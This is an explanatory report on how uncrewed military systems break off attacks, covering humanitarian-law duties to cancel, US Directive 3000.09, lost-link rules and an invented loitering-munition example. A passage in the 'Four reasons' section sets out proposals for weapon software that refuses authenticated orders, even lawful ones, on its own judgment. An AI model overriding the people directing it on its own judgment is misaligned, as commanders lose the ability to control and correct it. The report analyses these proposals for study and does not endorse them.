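# Mission Abort Criteria and Refusal Authority in Uncrewed Military Systems

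## What breaking off an attack and refusing an order mean for a machine

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or munition with no person aboard, steered either by a person at a distance or by its own software. When such a system carries a weapon, the force that launches it needs a way to stop the attack afterwards. A person can order the weapon to turn away, or the weapon can turn away by itself when it meets an abort criterion, a condition set beforehand that ends the mission or attack. A newer idea is that the software might refuse an order that conflicts with a higher-ranking rule or goal. Lawyers and engineers mostly discuss refusal as an ability that future weapons will have.

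Whatever the reason for stopping, the weapon must then take a fallback action, such as returning, holding, diverting or self-destructing.

### Who selects the target

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Both definitions follow the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. Under that policy, a specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

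The operator is the person who runs the weapon. The commander is whoever orders or approves the attack, and may be far from both the operator and the target.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how a force uses it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives several examples. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters unaided from the early 1990s, so it arguably met the US definition of an autonomous weapon decades ago. The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, and a force that follows it is using the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon.

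### An example for the sections that follow

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. The following example is invented, and later sections return to it.

A commander sends a loitering munition against an air-defence radar in a box 5 km square. Permission to attack lasts 30 minutes. The munition flies at 50 metres per second and can turn away until 3 seconds before impact.

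The munition crosses the box in 100 seconds and can fly 90 km before its permission expires, so it can search the box many times. At the 3-second limit, it is 150 metres from the target. After that, neither the operator nor the software can prevent the strike, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second could move 45 metres before impact. If the permission has to cover the impact itself, a munition on course to strike one second too late must turn away by 29 minutes 58 seconds, 2 seconds before the permission expires.

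A human operator has less time than the software. Suppose the video takes one second to arrive, the operator needs two seconds to react, and the command takes another second to reach the munition. The camera must then capture the problem at least 7 seconds before impact, when the munition is 350 metres away. The operator sees it one second later, at 300 metres.

Whether this munition is autonomous depends on the order. If the operator has chosen a particular radar and the munition goes after only that one, it is semi-autonomous. If the order is to attack any radar of a certain type inside the box, the munition selects the target and is autonomous, even though the airframe and software may be identical.

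Two sets of rules govern the attack. The first is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought; as Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, notes, others call it the laws of war or the laws of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former. The emitter in the box has to be an air-defence radar and not, for instance, the weather radar of a civilian airport.
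- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and to spare civilians, which includes calling off an attack in some circumstances.

Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* places the basic rule of distinction in Article 48 and the duty of precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

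The second set is the rules of engagement (ROE), a military's own orders on when and how it may use force. These are often stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid strikes within a certain distance of any hospital, even when IHL would allow them.

### From order to impact

US doctrine divides an attack on a target that emerges during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table follows *JP 3-60* (2018), the Department of Defense's joint manual on targeting. The right-hand column is an interpretation based on who makes the checks at each step.

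| Step | What happens | Who can still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target | Intelligence and operations staff, who can discard it or put it on the no-strike list |
| Fix | Sensors confirm its identity and location | The same staff, if they cannot identify it |
| Track | Sensors follow its movement | The same staff; if they lose the track, they usually have to repeat the fix |
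| Target | Staff check the law, ROE and other restrictions, estimate collateral damage and choose a weapon | The commander who approves the engagement, with advice from military lawyers |
| Engage | The order goes out and the unit attacks | The commander, the controlling agency, the operator or the weapon's software, until the last moment at which the weapon can turn away |
| Assess | Staff judge the damage | Nobody, although a commander can still withhold a second strike |

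The Pentagon has since replaced this 2018 edition. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, an article based on internal documents that Bloomberg saw, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists a revised Air Force targeting manual that incorporates the changes. The 2018 text is still useful for the order of the steps and the checks attached to them.

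Most of the legal and policy checks come in the fourth step, before anyone fires, but checking continues during the engagement. Under the 2018 doctrine, the attacking unit identifies the target before and throughout the engagement, watching for any change that may affect the decision. This has little practical effect for an artillery shell, which nobody can recall, but it matters a great deal for a loitering munition, because the engage step may last half an hour. During that time, the munition finds, fixes and tracks the target again with its own sensors, after the commander has given approval.

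The facts behind the approval can therefore go out of date. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval extends to hunting them one by one. Similarly, the crew of the radar in the example may drive it out of the box, or park it beside an apartment building that the collateral damage estimate did not include.

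### Four reasons a weapon may turn away

If the munition veers off during its final approach, 8 seconds before impact and 400 metres from the radar, there are at least four possible explanations.

In a **commanded abort**, a person gives the order during the mission. The US company AeroVironment calls this feature "wave-off" in its Switchblade family of loitering munitions. An operator who sees non-combatants near the target can abort at any time and then attack the same target or a different one, according to the company's statement in *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020). *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (ASDNews, 2025) describes newer models that keep wave-off and add onboard software that detects and classifies people, vehicles and vessels. The company still presents wave-off as separate from that software.

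In an **automatic abort**, the machine breaks off because it has met an abort criterion. In the example, the munition turns away without waiting for anyone if the 30 minutes run out or the radar moves outside the box. US policy requires weapons to be designed so that, if they cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, they end it or obtain further input from the operator.

A **refusal** is a machine's rejection of an authenticated order because the order conflicts with a rule or goal it ranks higher. An order is authenticated when the machine has confirmed that it comes from someone entitled to give it, so rejecting a forged command is a security measure, not a refusal. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, gives the example of a weapon that does not obey a command to destroy a target because many civilians are close by. Grimal and Pollard propose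 that a future system should reject even an order that complies with international humanitarian law if it finds evidence of human error, such as a decision driven by revenge. Refusal authority is permission from a system's designers or commanders for it to refuse certain orders.

A **malfunction** is a fault that makes the weapon do something its designers did not intend. For example, a coding error might cause the munition to lose track of the radar and abandon its approach. A fault can closely resemble a safeguard, as a case from civil aviation shows. Anti-stall systems push an aircraft's nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, and Grimal and Pollard use them as a model of a machine that corrects human error for the better. They also note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the whole Boeing 737 Max fleet in 2019. The faulty system also pushed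 the nose down, but at the wrong time.

The line between automatic abort and refusal is the hardest of these to draw. One useful test is whether the order, including its conditions, still requires the machine to attack. Once the 30 minutes expire it no longer does, so a munition that turns away is following its instructions. But suppose the manufacturer has built in a rule against striking when people are within 50 metres, and the commander, who never adopted this rule, orders the strike anyway. A munition that turns away is then refusing. If the commander had written the same rule into the mission, the same line of code would have produced an automatic abort. Holland Michel uses a broader concept of refusal, and suggests that people who call for failsafe mechanisms and self-destruct features have endorsed it, perhaps without realising it.

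A single event can also belong to more than one category. Suppose jamming cuts the data connection between operator and munition, known as a lost link, and the munition has instructions to hold when this happens. The Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so the lost link is a failure, but the munition's response is an automatic abort that worked as planned.

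None of this is visible from the ground. The radar crew, a journalist or a foreign investigator would see only a drone approach and veer off. Holland Michel similarly writes that the practical consequences of a machine's refusal might be indistinguishable from those of a person's deliberate choice to comply with the law.

A dispute over the war in Libya suggests that such questions are hard to settle from outside. According to Just Security, a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. An attack that did not happen leaves even less to examine than these attacks, which went ahead.

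People with access to the weapon's records can learn more, because a log could show whether the munition received an abort command, met an abort criterion, rejected an order or reported a fault. But the log may be misleading. If a defective camera indicates people where there are none, the software will record a proper automatic abort, and only an examination of the camera would reveal the malfunction.

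### False aborts and missed aborts

A weapon that can break off an attack may make two kinds of error. It may break off a lawful attack that should have continued, which is a false abort, or continue an attack that should have ended, which is a missed abort. An abort required by the rules of engagement is not a false abort, even if international humanitarian law would have permitted the strike. Human operators make both errors too. An operator may mistake soldiers for civilians on a blurred screen, or fail to notice the civilians at all.

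The attacking force suffers most of the harm from a false abort. In the example, the radar survives, and aircraft due to pass through the area must face it or stay away. The munition may also be lost if it cannot land and its fallback action is to self-destruct. Military planners take these losses seriously. The 2018 doctrine tells commanders facing a time-sensitive target to balance the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of not engaging. The directive also requires forces to minimise failures, but it explains that they need not do so by holding fire every time.

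A missed abort first harms the people near the target, who may be civilians or friendly troops. Commanders and their government may face legal and political consequences afterwards. The civilians at risk have no say in how readily the weapon breaks off an attack.

The harm from each error also changes during the mission. An early false abort does fairly little harm if the munition can turn away and try again. If ours breaks off in the tenth minute, it has 20 minutes left for another approach, and the operator can use some of that time to take a second look. If it breaks off in the last minute, the permission will probably expire before it can return, and the radar survives unless the commander extends the permission or sends another weapon. A second attempt can never correct a missed abort, because a person's decision to stop comes too late once the last 3 seconds begin.

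## When the law requires an attack to be called off

Until those last 3 seconds begin, somebody may have a legal duty to stop the attack. The duty comes mainly from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which Britain reprints in a schedule to the *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*. Attackers have to cancel the attack, or at least suspend it, once any of these facts "becomes apparent":

- the target is not in fact military;
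- the target has special protection, as a hospital or a historic monument does; or
- the expected civilian harm would be disproportionate.

Cancelling an attack ends it, while suspending an attack only pauses it. In the example, the operator can suspend the attack by sending the munition back to circling, or cancel it by ordering the munition to destroy itself over open ground.

The presence of civilians does not by itself trigger the duty to call off an attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, stresses that forces may lawfully attack knowing that civilians will suffer, provided that the target is military, the attacker has minimised the harm and the harm is proportionate. If the radar protects a major airbase, one motorist on a nearby road might not make the strike excessive. The commander may still call it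 off, and the ROE may require this.

Customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding, imposes a similar duty. It applies even to states that never ratified the treaty, such as the United States. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets the law of war, published a list of customary rules, although the US government has criticised the ICRC's methods. Rule 19 requires each party to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive. The rule covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

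Britain holds that the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57(2)(b) binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so, although the article omits the word "feasible" and so looks stricter than the customary rule. Britain set out this position in statements it lodged on joining the protocol, which the *International Review of the Red Cross* printed in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1998). It also takes "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. According to the ICRC's online casebook, there are continuing disputes over which precautions are feasible, and the importance and urgency of destroying the target may be relevant.

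For the munition in the example, whether calling off the attack is feasible depends on how long before impact the camera captures a problem. Between 7 and 3 seconds before impact, it is too late for the operator to act, and only the software could.

The words "becomes apparent" cause a different difficulty, because nothing will become apparent to anyone if a weapon sends no pictures back. Article 57(1) requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that this is a binding duty in its own right, which closes part of this gap. When time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must also update the information and check that the target is still lawful.

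### Who has to stop the attack

The duties to verify a target and choose suitable weapons fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel is not limited to them. Quéguiner considers this difference meaningful because the people who plan modern attacks are often not the people who carry them out. On this reading, the duty to cancel applies personally to every member of the armed forces who learns something during the operation that the planners did not know.

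On 14 April 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO attacked a convoy several times that its planners believed was military. The planners then began to have doubts, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower, steadier aircraft to look. When it was reported that civilian vehicles were mixed with military ones, they cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the pause but adds that the planners might still be liable, because they should have had doubts before the first wave.

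In the other example, which NATO described at a press briefing on 18 April, a pilot launched an attack on an enemy radar and then noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon away, and it exploded harmlessly in the woods. This was a commanded abort in this report's terms, and Quéguiner cites it to show that the duty to call off an attack can continue after launch.

Some commentators would excuse pilots and tank drivers from judging proportionality in a large coordinated operation, because they cannot see its overall military advantage. Destroying one bridge may look pointless to the crew, even if destroying every bridge on the river would halt an army. Quéguiner accepts this reasoning but thinks it can mislead. He imagines a tank driver who sees a crowd of fleeing civilians take refuge under the bridge. The driver cannot assume that the planners allowed for them, and must at least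 pause to let them leave or ask for confirmation of the order.

*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the researcher Merel Ekelhof's description of a fighter pilot who cannot see the target because of bad weather. The pilot relies on the staff and lawyer who approved the target, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. Nothing new becomes apparent to the pilot, who therefore has no reason to stop. The tank driver, by contrast, has both the information and the power to act on it, and these matter more than rank.

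Software may one day have both as well, but that would not give it legal duties. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, and that an inanimate object could not assume one. The available remedies also support this view. Courts can punish a person for a war crime, and a state must make reparation for violations by its forces, but neither remedy can be applied to a munition. Software can at most carry out a check for which someone remains answerable.

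Lawyers disagree about how much of the checking a person may hand over to a machine. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, quotes the ICRC as saying that the rules call for context-specific judgements by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that any AI system must enable combatants to make them. Jensen replies that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without reserving it for humans, and that a machine may eventually do it as well or better. Jensen also denies that this leaves a gap in accountability, because responsibility extends to commanders at every level and to those who research, produce, review and approve the weapon. This establishes whom to blame after an attack, but it is less help 8 seconds before impact, when most of those people are elsewhere and know nothing of the problem.

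Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky give another reason for keeping a person involved. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always show more restraint than the rules demand. They fear that autonomous weapons, even if they followed every rule, would systematically use as much force as the law allows. A munition whose only abort criteria came from Article 57(2)(b) would behave this way.

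### When nobody can reach the weapon

Suppose jamming cuts the link to the munition in the fifth minute, and a family takes shelter beside the radar in the twelfth. The operator does not know they are there and could do nothing if she did. No international court appears to have decided what the duty to cancel an attack requires in such a case, and lawyers have given at least three different answers.

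The law may require nothing more after the link fails, because the duty to call off the attack ended with the last human decision. Jensen accepts that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a shot from a field gun, are impossible to cancel once they have begun. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, who trace this problem back to the first person who threw a rock in anger. The British statement on Article 57 supports the same conclusion, since nobody has the practical possibility of stopping the attack after the link fails.

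The weakness of this view is that a rock lands moments after somebody has chosen its target, whereas a loitering munition may search for half an hour. If the munition's order covers any radar of a certain type, nobody has chosen a particular target when the link fails. The view also gives forces a reason to buy weapons they cannot recall. Quéguiner's account of precision weapons suggests a partial remedy. States have no duty to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but they must use the ones they own whenever this is practically possible. If the same reasoning holds for aborts, a force that owns a recallable munition could not freely choose one that cannot respond to later information.

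Jensen argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. He expects states to check for this ability when they review a new weapon's legality. Grimal and Pollard go further, believing that the duty to take precautions will oblige future commanders to use artificial intelligence that can question their decisions, and to respect its refusal to follow an order.

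Article 57 sets no design standard for weapons, and forces lawfully fire missiles that cannot turn back. Anyone who wants a stricter rule for autonomous weapons has to explain why they should be treated differently. The best explanation is probably that an autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, so the launch is no longer the last point at which a person or machine decides to attack.

The onboard software behind a built-in abort might detect that the target is an ambulance, or that it has left the box. But to decide whether civilian harm is excessive, the software would also need information on how much destroying the radar would help the wider operation, which a tank driver may not know. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, doubts that a system could learn proportionality at all, because training would need precise labels and the legal terms are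 vague, perhaps by design.

The most restrictive answer, which the ICRC comes closest to giving, is that a force may not launch such a weapon where circumstances could change. If combatants must be able to make context-specific judgements, they should not send a weapon beyond their reach into a place where a new judgement may be needed. In 2021 the ICRC called for limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons use, and suggested confining these weapons to situations where no civilians are present. It asked states to adopt these limits as new binding rules, which UN talks are still discussing, so they are weak evidence of what Article 57 already requires.

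The treaty refers to harm that an attacker can expect, which is narrower than harm that might occur. Taken literally, a ban on use wherever circumstances could change would outlaw most artillery, because civilians can always walk into the path of a shell. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* likewise argues that the mere possibility of mistakenly hitting a civilian object does not make a weapon's use unlawful.

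A rough estimate of expected harm shows why flight time matters so much. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 per cent chance, an invented figure, that civilians will settle beside the radar and stay there. If the commander fires a shell that takes 20 seconds to arrive, the chance that they will be there at impact is about 0.3 per cent. If the munition strikes at the end of its 30 minutes, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. An onboard check that noticed the civilians nine times out of ten would reduce the chance of hitting them to about 2.6 per cent.

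The most defensible reading of the present law seems to be that, before launch, the commander must count the risk that circumstances will change as part of the expected harm, and must count it in full if nothing can stop the weapon later. On this reading, no general rule requires an abort mechanism. But some missions would be unlawful without one, even though the same commander could lawfully order them with a shorter time limit, a smaller or emptier operating area, or a munition that checks before it strikes.

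### Weapons that must disarm themselves

For a few weapons, states have written the requirement into treaties. The oldest is Hague Convention VIII of 1907, on naval mines that explode on contact. Article 1 forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

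These rules in effect require automatic aborts. The rule for unanchored mines resembles a modern lost-link rule because its time limit starts when human control ends. States that did not yet own suitable mines undertook to convert theirs as soon as possible.

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons includes a Technical Annex that limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain active. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one in a thousand activated mines working after 120 days.

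If a force scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after a month and 10 after four months. If 1,000 do remain after a month, the backup has to disable 99 per cent of the mines that the main mechanism missed. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already made. Most countries have since banned anti-personnel mines under a separate 1997 treaty, so the limits matter mainly to those outside it.

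The two treaties can support opposite conclusions about Article 57. They show that states know how to require a built-in abort when they want one, which suggests that they left it out of Article 57 deliberately. They also show that states have accepted for more than a century that some weapons should become harmless after leaving human control, which could support reading a similar requirement into Article 57. The treaties' criteria are elapsed time, a broken mooring and a missed target, none of which requires judgement about people. They are therefore a good precedent for the 30-minute limit in the example, but a poor one for software that assesses civilian harm.

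### What to do in doubt

The duty to cancel applies when a problem becomes apparent, but an operator will often have only a suspicion. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

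The presumption about objects covers only those whose normal use is civilian. It would apply to the weather radar of a civilian airport, but not to a radar on a military truck.

Britain has narrowed the presumption about persons further. According to its 1998 statements, the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and it does not override the commander's duty to protect their troops. The United States long denied that customary law contained such presumptions, including in the 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual*. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the passage, and commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This moves US policy much closer to the treaty, though the treaty's presumption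 depends on whether doubt remains rather than on what the information indicates.

The law is less clear about doubt that arises after approval. On a literal reading of Article 57(2)(b), doubt alone does not require an attack to be suspended or cancelled, because it has not yet become apparent that the attack would be unlawful. Quéguiner describes a stricter practice. If an aircrew sent to bomb a command post sees a protective emblem on it, for example, they must suspend the attack, report the emblem and ask for confirmation. They may not go ahead unless further information confirms that the target is military. Quéguiner also considers a raid on mere suspicion a violation of the principle of distinction, and criticises reported US strikes in Iraq in 2003 on buildings believed to contain enemy leaders. US forces had located those leaders partly through their satellite phones.

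The aircrew's procedure suits a loitering munition well as long as the link works, because the munition can circle while the operator seeks confirmation. If the link has failed, no confirmation can reach the munition. A programmer who followed Quéguiner would have it turn away if doubt remained.

The programmer would also need to decide how much doubt is too much, and neither treaty article gives a figure. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to the usual idea of a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough", because they argue that forces do not choose targets that way. If they are right, setting one minimum confidence score at the factory for every mission would implement the law poorly.

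### People who surrender or are wounded

A person can stop being a lawful target during an attack. Article 41 of the protocol protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists three such groups: people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Article 41 also protects people whom an attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, so an honest failure to notice is not always an excuse.

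In a 2015 article, *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined whether autonomous weapons must be able to recognise surrender. Sparrow does not think they all must. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be ethical to use if the time between launch and impact is so short that its targets have little opportunity to give up. The objection to such weapons grows stronger as they become more autonomous and fly for longer. By this standard, a munition that hunts soldiers for 30 minutes is much harder to defend than a guided shell.

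*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers the objection that recognising surrender requires reading minds. The law requires only a clear expression of intent, which the person surrendering must provide. Soldiers can lay down their weapons and raise their hands or a white flag, pilots can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. According to the article, machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and some autonomous platforms already do. This answers the mind-reading objection well, but it helps less when a soldier surrenders in the dark, behind a wall or out of the camera's view, where Sparrow's worry about reliability also applies.

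Wounds are harder to judge, because a badly injured soldier may go on fighting. The article relies on the Rendulic Rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, under which courts judge combatants on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the enemy before firing, so they must meet a higher standard than a helicopter crew overhead. Applied to machines, the rule could reward poor sensors, since a munition without a camera would never have any information to act on. The article partly addresses this problem by saying that attackers must either be able to recognise an incapacitated enemy or operate under limits that prevent attacks unless the enemy is clearly not incapacitated.

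Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to uncrewed vehicles. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, and its crew dropped him a note with instructions to follow the drone. It led him to Ukrainian lines, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region using only flying drones and ground robots. These cases show that soldiers will try to surrender to a machine and that a remote operator can accept. They don't show that software could recognise a surrender, because in both cases people were steering the machines and recognised it on video.

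The munition in the example is aimed at a radar, and better recognition would not solve the problem this creates. Suppose the crew come out with their hands up and stand next to the radar. Nobody may target them any longer, but the radar is still a military objective. The proportionality test in Article 57(2)(b) covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects, and soldiers who have surrendered are not civilians. That paragraph therefore does not clearly require the operator to turn the munition away, although the law does not prevent her from doing so.

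## What governments' published policies require

A government can demand more restraint from its own forces than the law requires. It can forbid a strike on a radar while its surrendering crew stand beside it, or decline to buy munitions that cannot break off an attack. Forces keep most of their rules of engagement secret, so published policies on autonomous weapons are the best public evidence of what governments require.

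US Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of these policies. When the Pentagon issued it in November 2012, no other country had published a comparable policy, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replaced it with a new version in January 2023.

The directive is an internal order that binds the armed forces and the rest of the Department of Defense, but not the CIA, which has also used armed drones. It sets design rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to review some of the autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking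 Defense (2023). That is fair for the directive as a whole, but several changes concern when a weapon must stop.

### Limits of time and place

The Department of Defense's 2012 text required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to terminate the engagement or "seek additional human operator input before continuing". The 2023 text adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the timeframe, and replaces "seek" with "obtain".

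The new verb may be only a stylistic change, but it would affect the munition in the example if the link failed and the 30 minutes ran out. Under the 2012 text, a designer could have argued that the munition met the policy by requesting instructions, even if it received none. Under the 2023 text, the munition must receive instructions before it can continue, so without a link it has to end the engagement.

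The geographic limit is the more visible addition. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre (2023) concludes in *Noteworthy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch criticises much of the revision but welcomes the geographic limit.

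Scharre's reading follows from the text, but the bounds may be very wide, because they depend on what the commander and operator intend and the directive sets no maximum. A commander could set a limit of 10 hours and a box 100 km on each side, which has 400 times the area of the box in the example. A munition flying at 50 metres per second would travel 1,800 km in that time. It would still comply if it stopped at the edge of the box and at the end of the tenth hour.

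The clause also omits most of what the duty to cancel an attack covers. A machine can easily check time and place, but neither shows whether a family has sheltered beside the radar. The 2023 text comes closer to covering this by adding a requirement that, for weapons that go through senior review, the design and the plan for use together account for "risks to non-targets", consistent with the commander's intent. Scharre considers this an important addition. A force could meet the requirement with software that looks for people, or by using the weapon only in empty areas.

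The 2023 directive also softened the standard for testing, training and doctrine. In 2012 they were to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required, and now they are to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. Human Rights Watch counts that phrase six times in the new directive and not once in the old, and Scharre also calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is arguably more realistic, since no test programme can ensure that software will never fail, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive publishes no figures for them.

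### When the link fails

Under the 2012 directive, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon carried on or built into an uncrewed platform was not permitted to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive has no such rule.

The old rule never required an abort. If the link failed after the operator had selected a radar, the munition could still attack that radar but could not switch to another one it found nearby.

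The deletion probably matters less than it seems to. A weapon that chose its own targets whenever it lost its link would have an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review for any weapon with such a mode unless another exemption applies. The 2012 text also required senior approval for weapons that fell outside its conditions. But it stated plainly what the weapon must not do when the link failed, which an engineer now has to work out from the definitions in the 2023 text.

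The remaining requirements on lost links are indirect. A lost link counts as a failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But a lost link is not by itself an abort criterion, so the munition may keep searching until it reaches its limits of time and area. It is odd that the policy covers lost links so little, because the Congressional Research Service expects lethal autonomous weapons to be used mainly where communications are degraded or denied.

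### Weapons that skip the senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are in both groups. The munition in the example would need both approvals if it was ordered to attack any radar of a certain type, but neither if it could attack only a radar that the operator had selected.

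Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, mainly defensive ones that an operator supervises. In the 2012 version, these systems protected crewed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft from sudden or massed attacks, and they could not select humans as targets. The 2023 version limits them to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Scharre considers the substance unchanged, but equipment can have people inside, and his examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles.

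The exemption grew in 2023. A supervised weapon defending a base no longer has to be located at the base, and supervised weapons may now defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that under the old rule, people close to the weapon could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. With nobody nearby, the operator's power to stop the weapon depends on a network. The operator must still be able to step in, but the directive has no specific rule for what the weapon should do if the network fails.

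For weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, the 2023 text also omits the condition that they be used against sudden or massed attacks. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as its weapon defends it against equipment and not people.

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still follow the directive's design rules, including the requirement to end an engagement at the limits of time and area, which applies to every weapon the directive covers. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, but not the general rule on time and area. A munition fielded under a waiver must therefore still stop at its limits, although no senior official has to verify beforehand that its design will make it do so.

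Before the directive changed in 2023, three officials had to request a waiver together. Scharre reads the new wording as letting any one of them request it alone. The waiver clause no longer expressly preserves the legal review of the weapon, but another paragraph of the directive still requires one.

The directive excludes some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator guides by hand. A small attack drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target arguably belongs to the last group. Its pilot can break off the attack, but the directive does not require the drone to have an automatic abort.

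### Human judgement

The directive's best-known sentence, which is the same in both versions, requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) interprets the phrase as a requirement for people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Someone must assess the surroundings and choose to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. This interpretation does not require manual control or a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. In the example, a commander who studied the box and approved a 30-minute search could have exercised enough judgement before launch, even if nobody watched the final approach.

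Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, citing the directive, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This may describe what US forces do, but it describes the directive's requirements poorly.

Human Rights Watch also criticises the removal of the word "control" from several passages. The 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". A Pentagon official explained that the old word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement. The new wording still covers hijacking. The broader objection to removing "control" is stronger, because control includes the physical ability to stop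 a weapon as well as the decision to use it. A commander may have exercised good judgement at launch and be unable to stop the munition ten minutes later.

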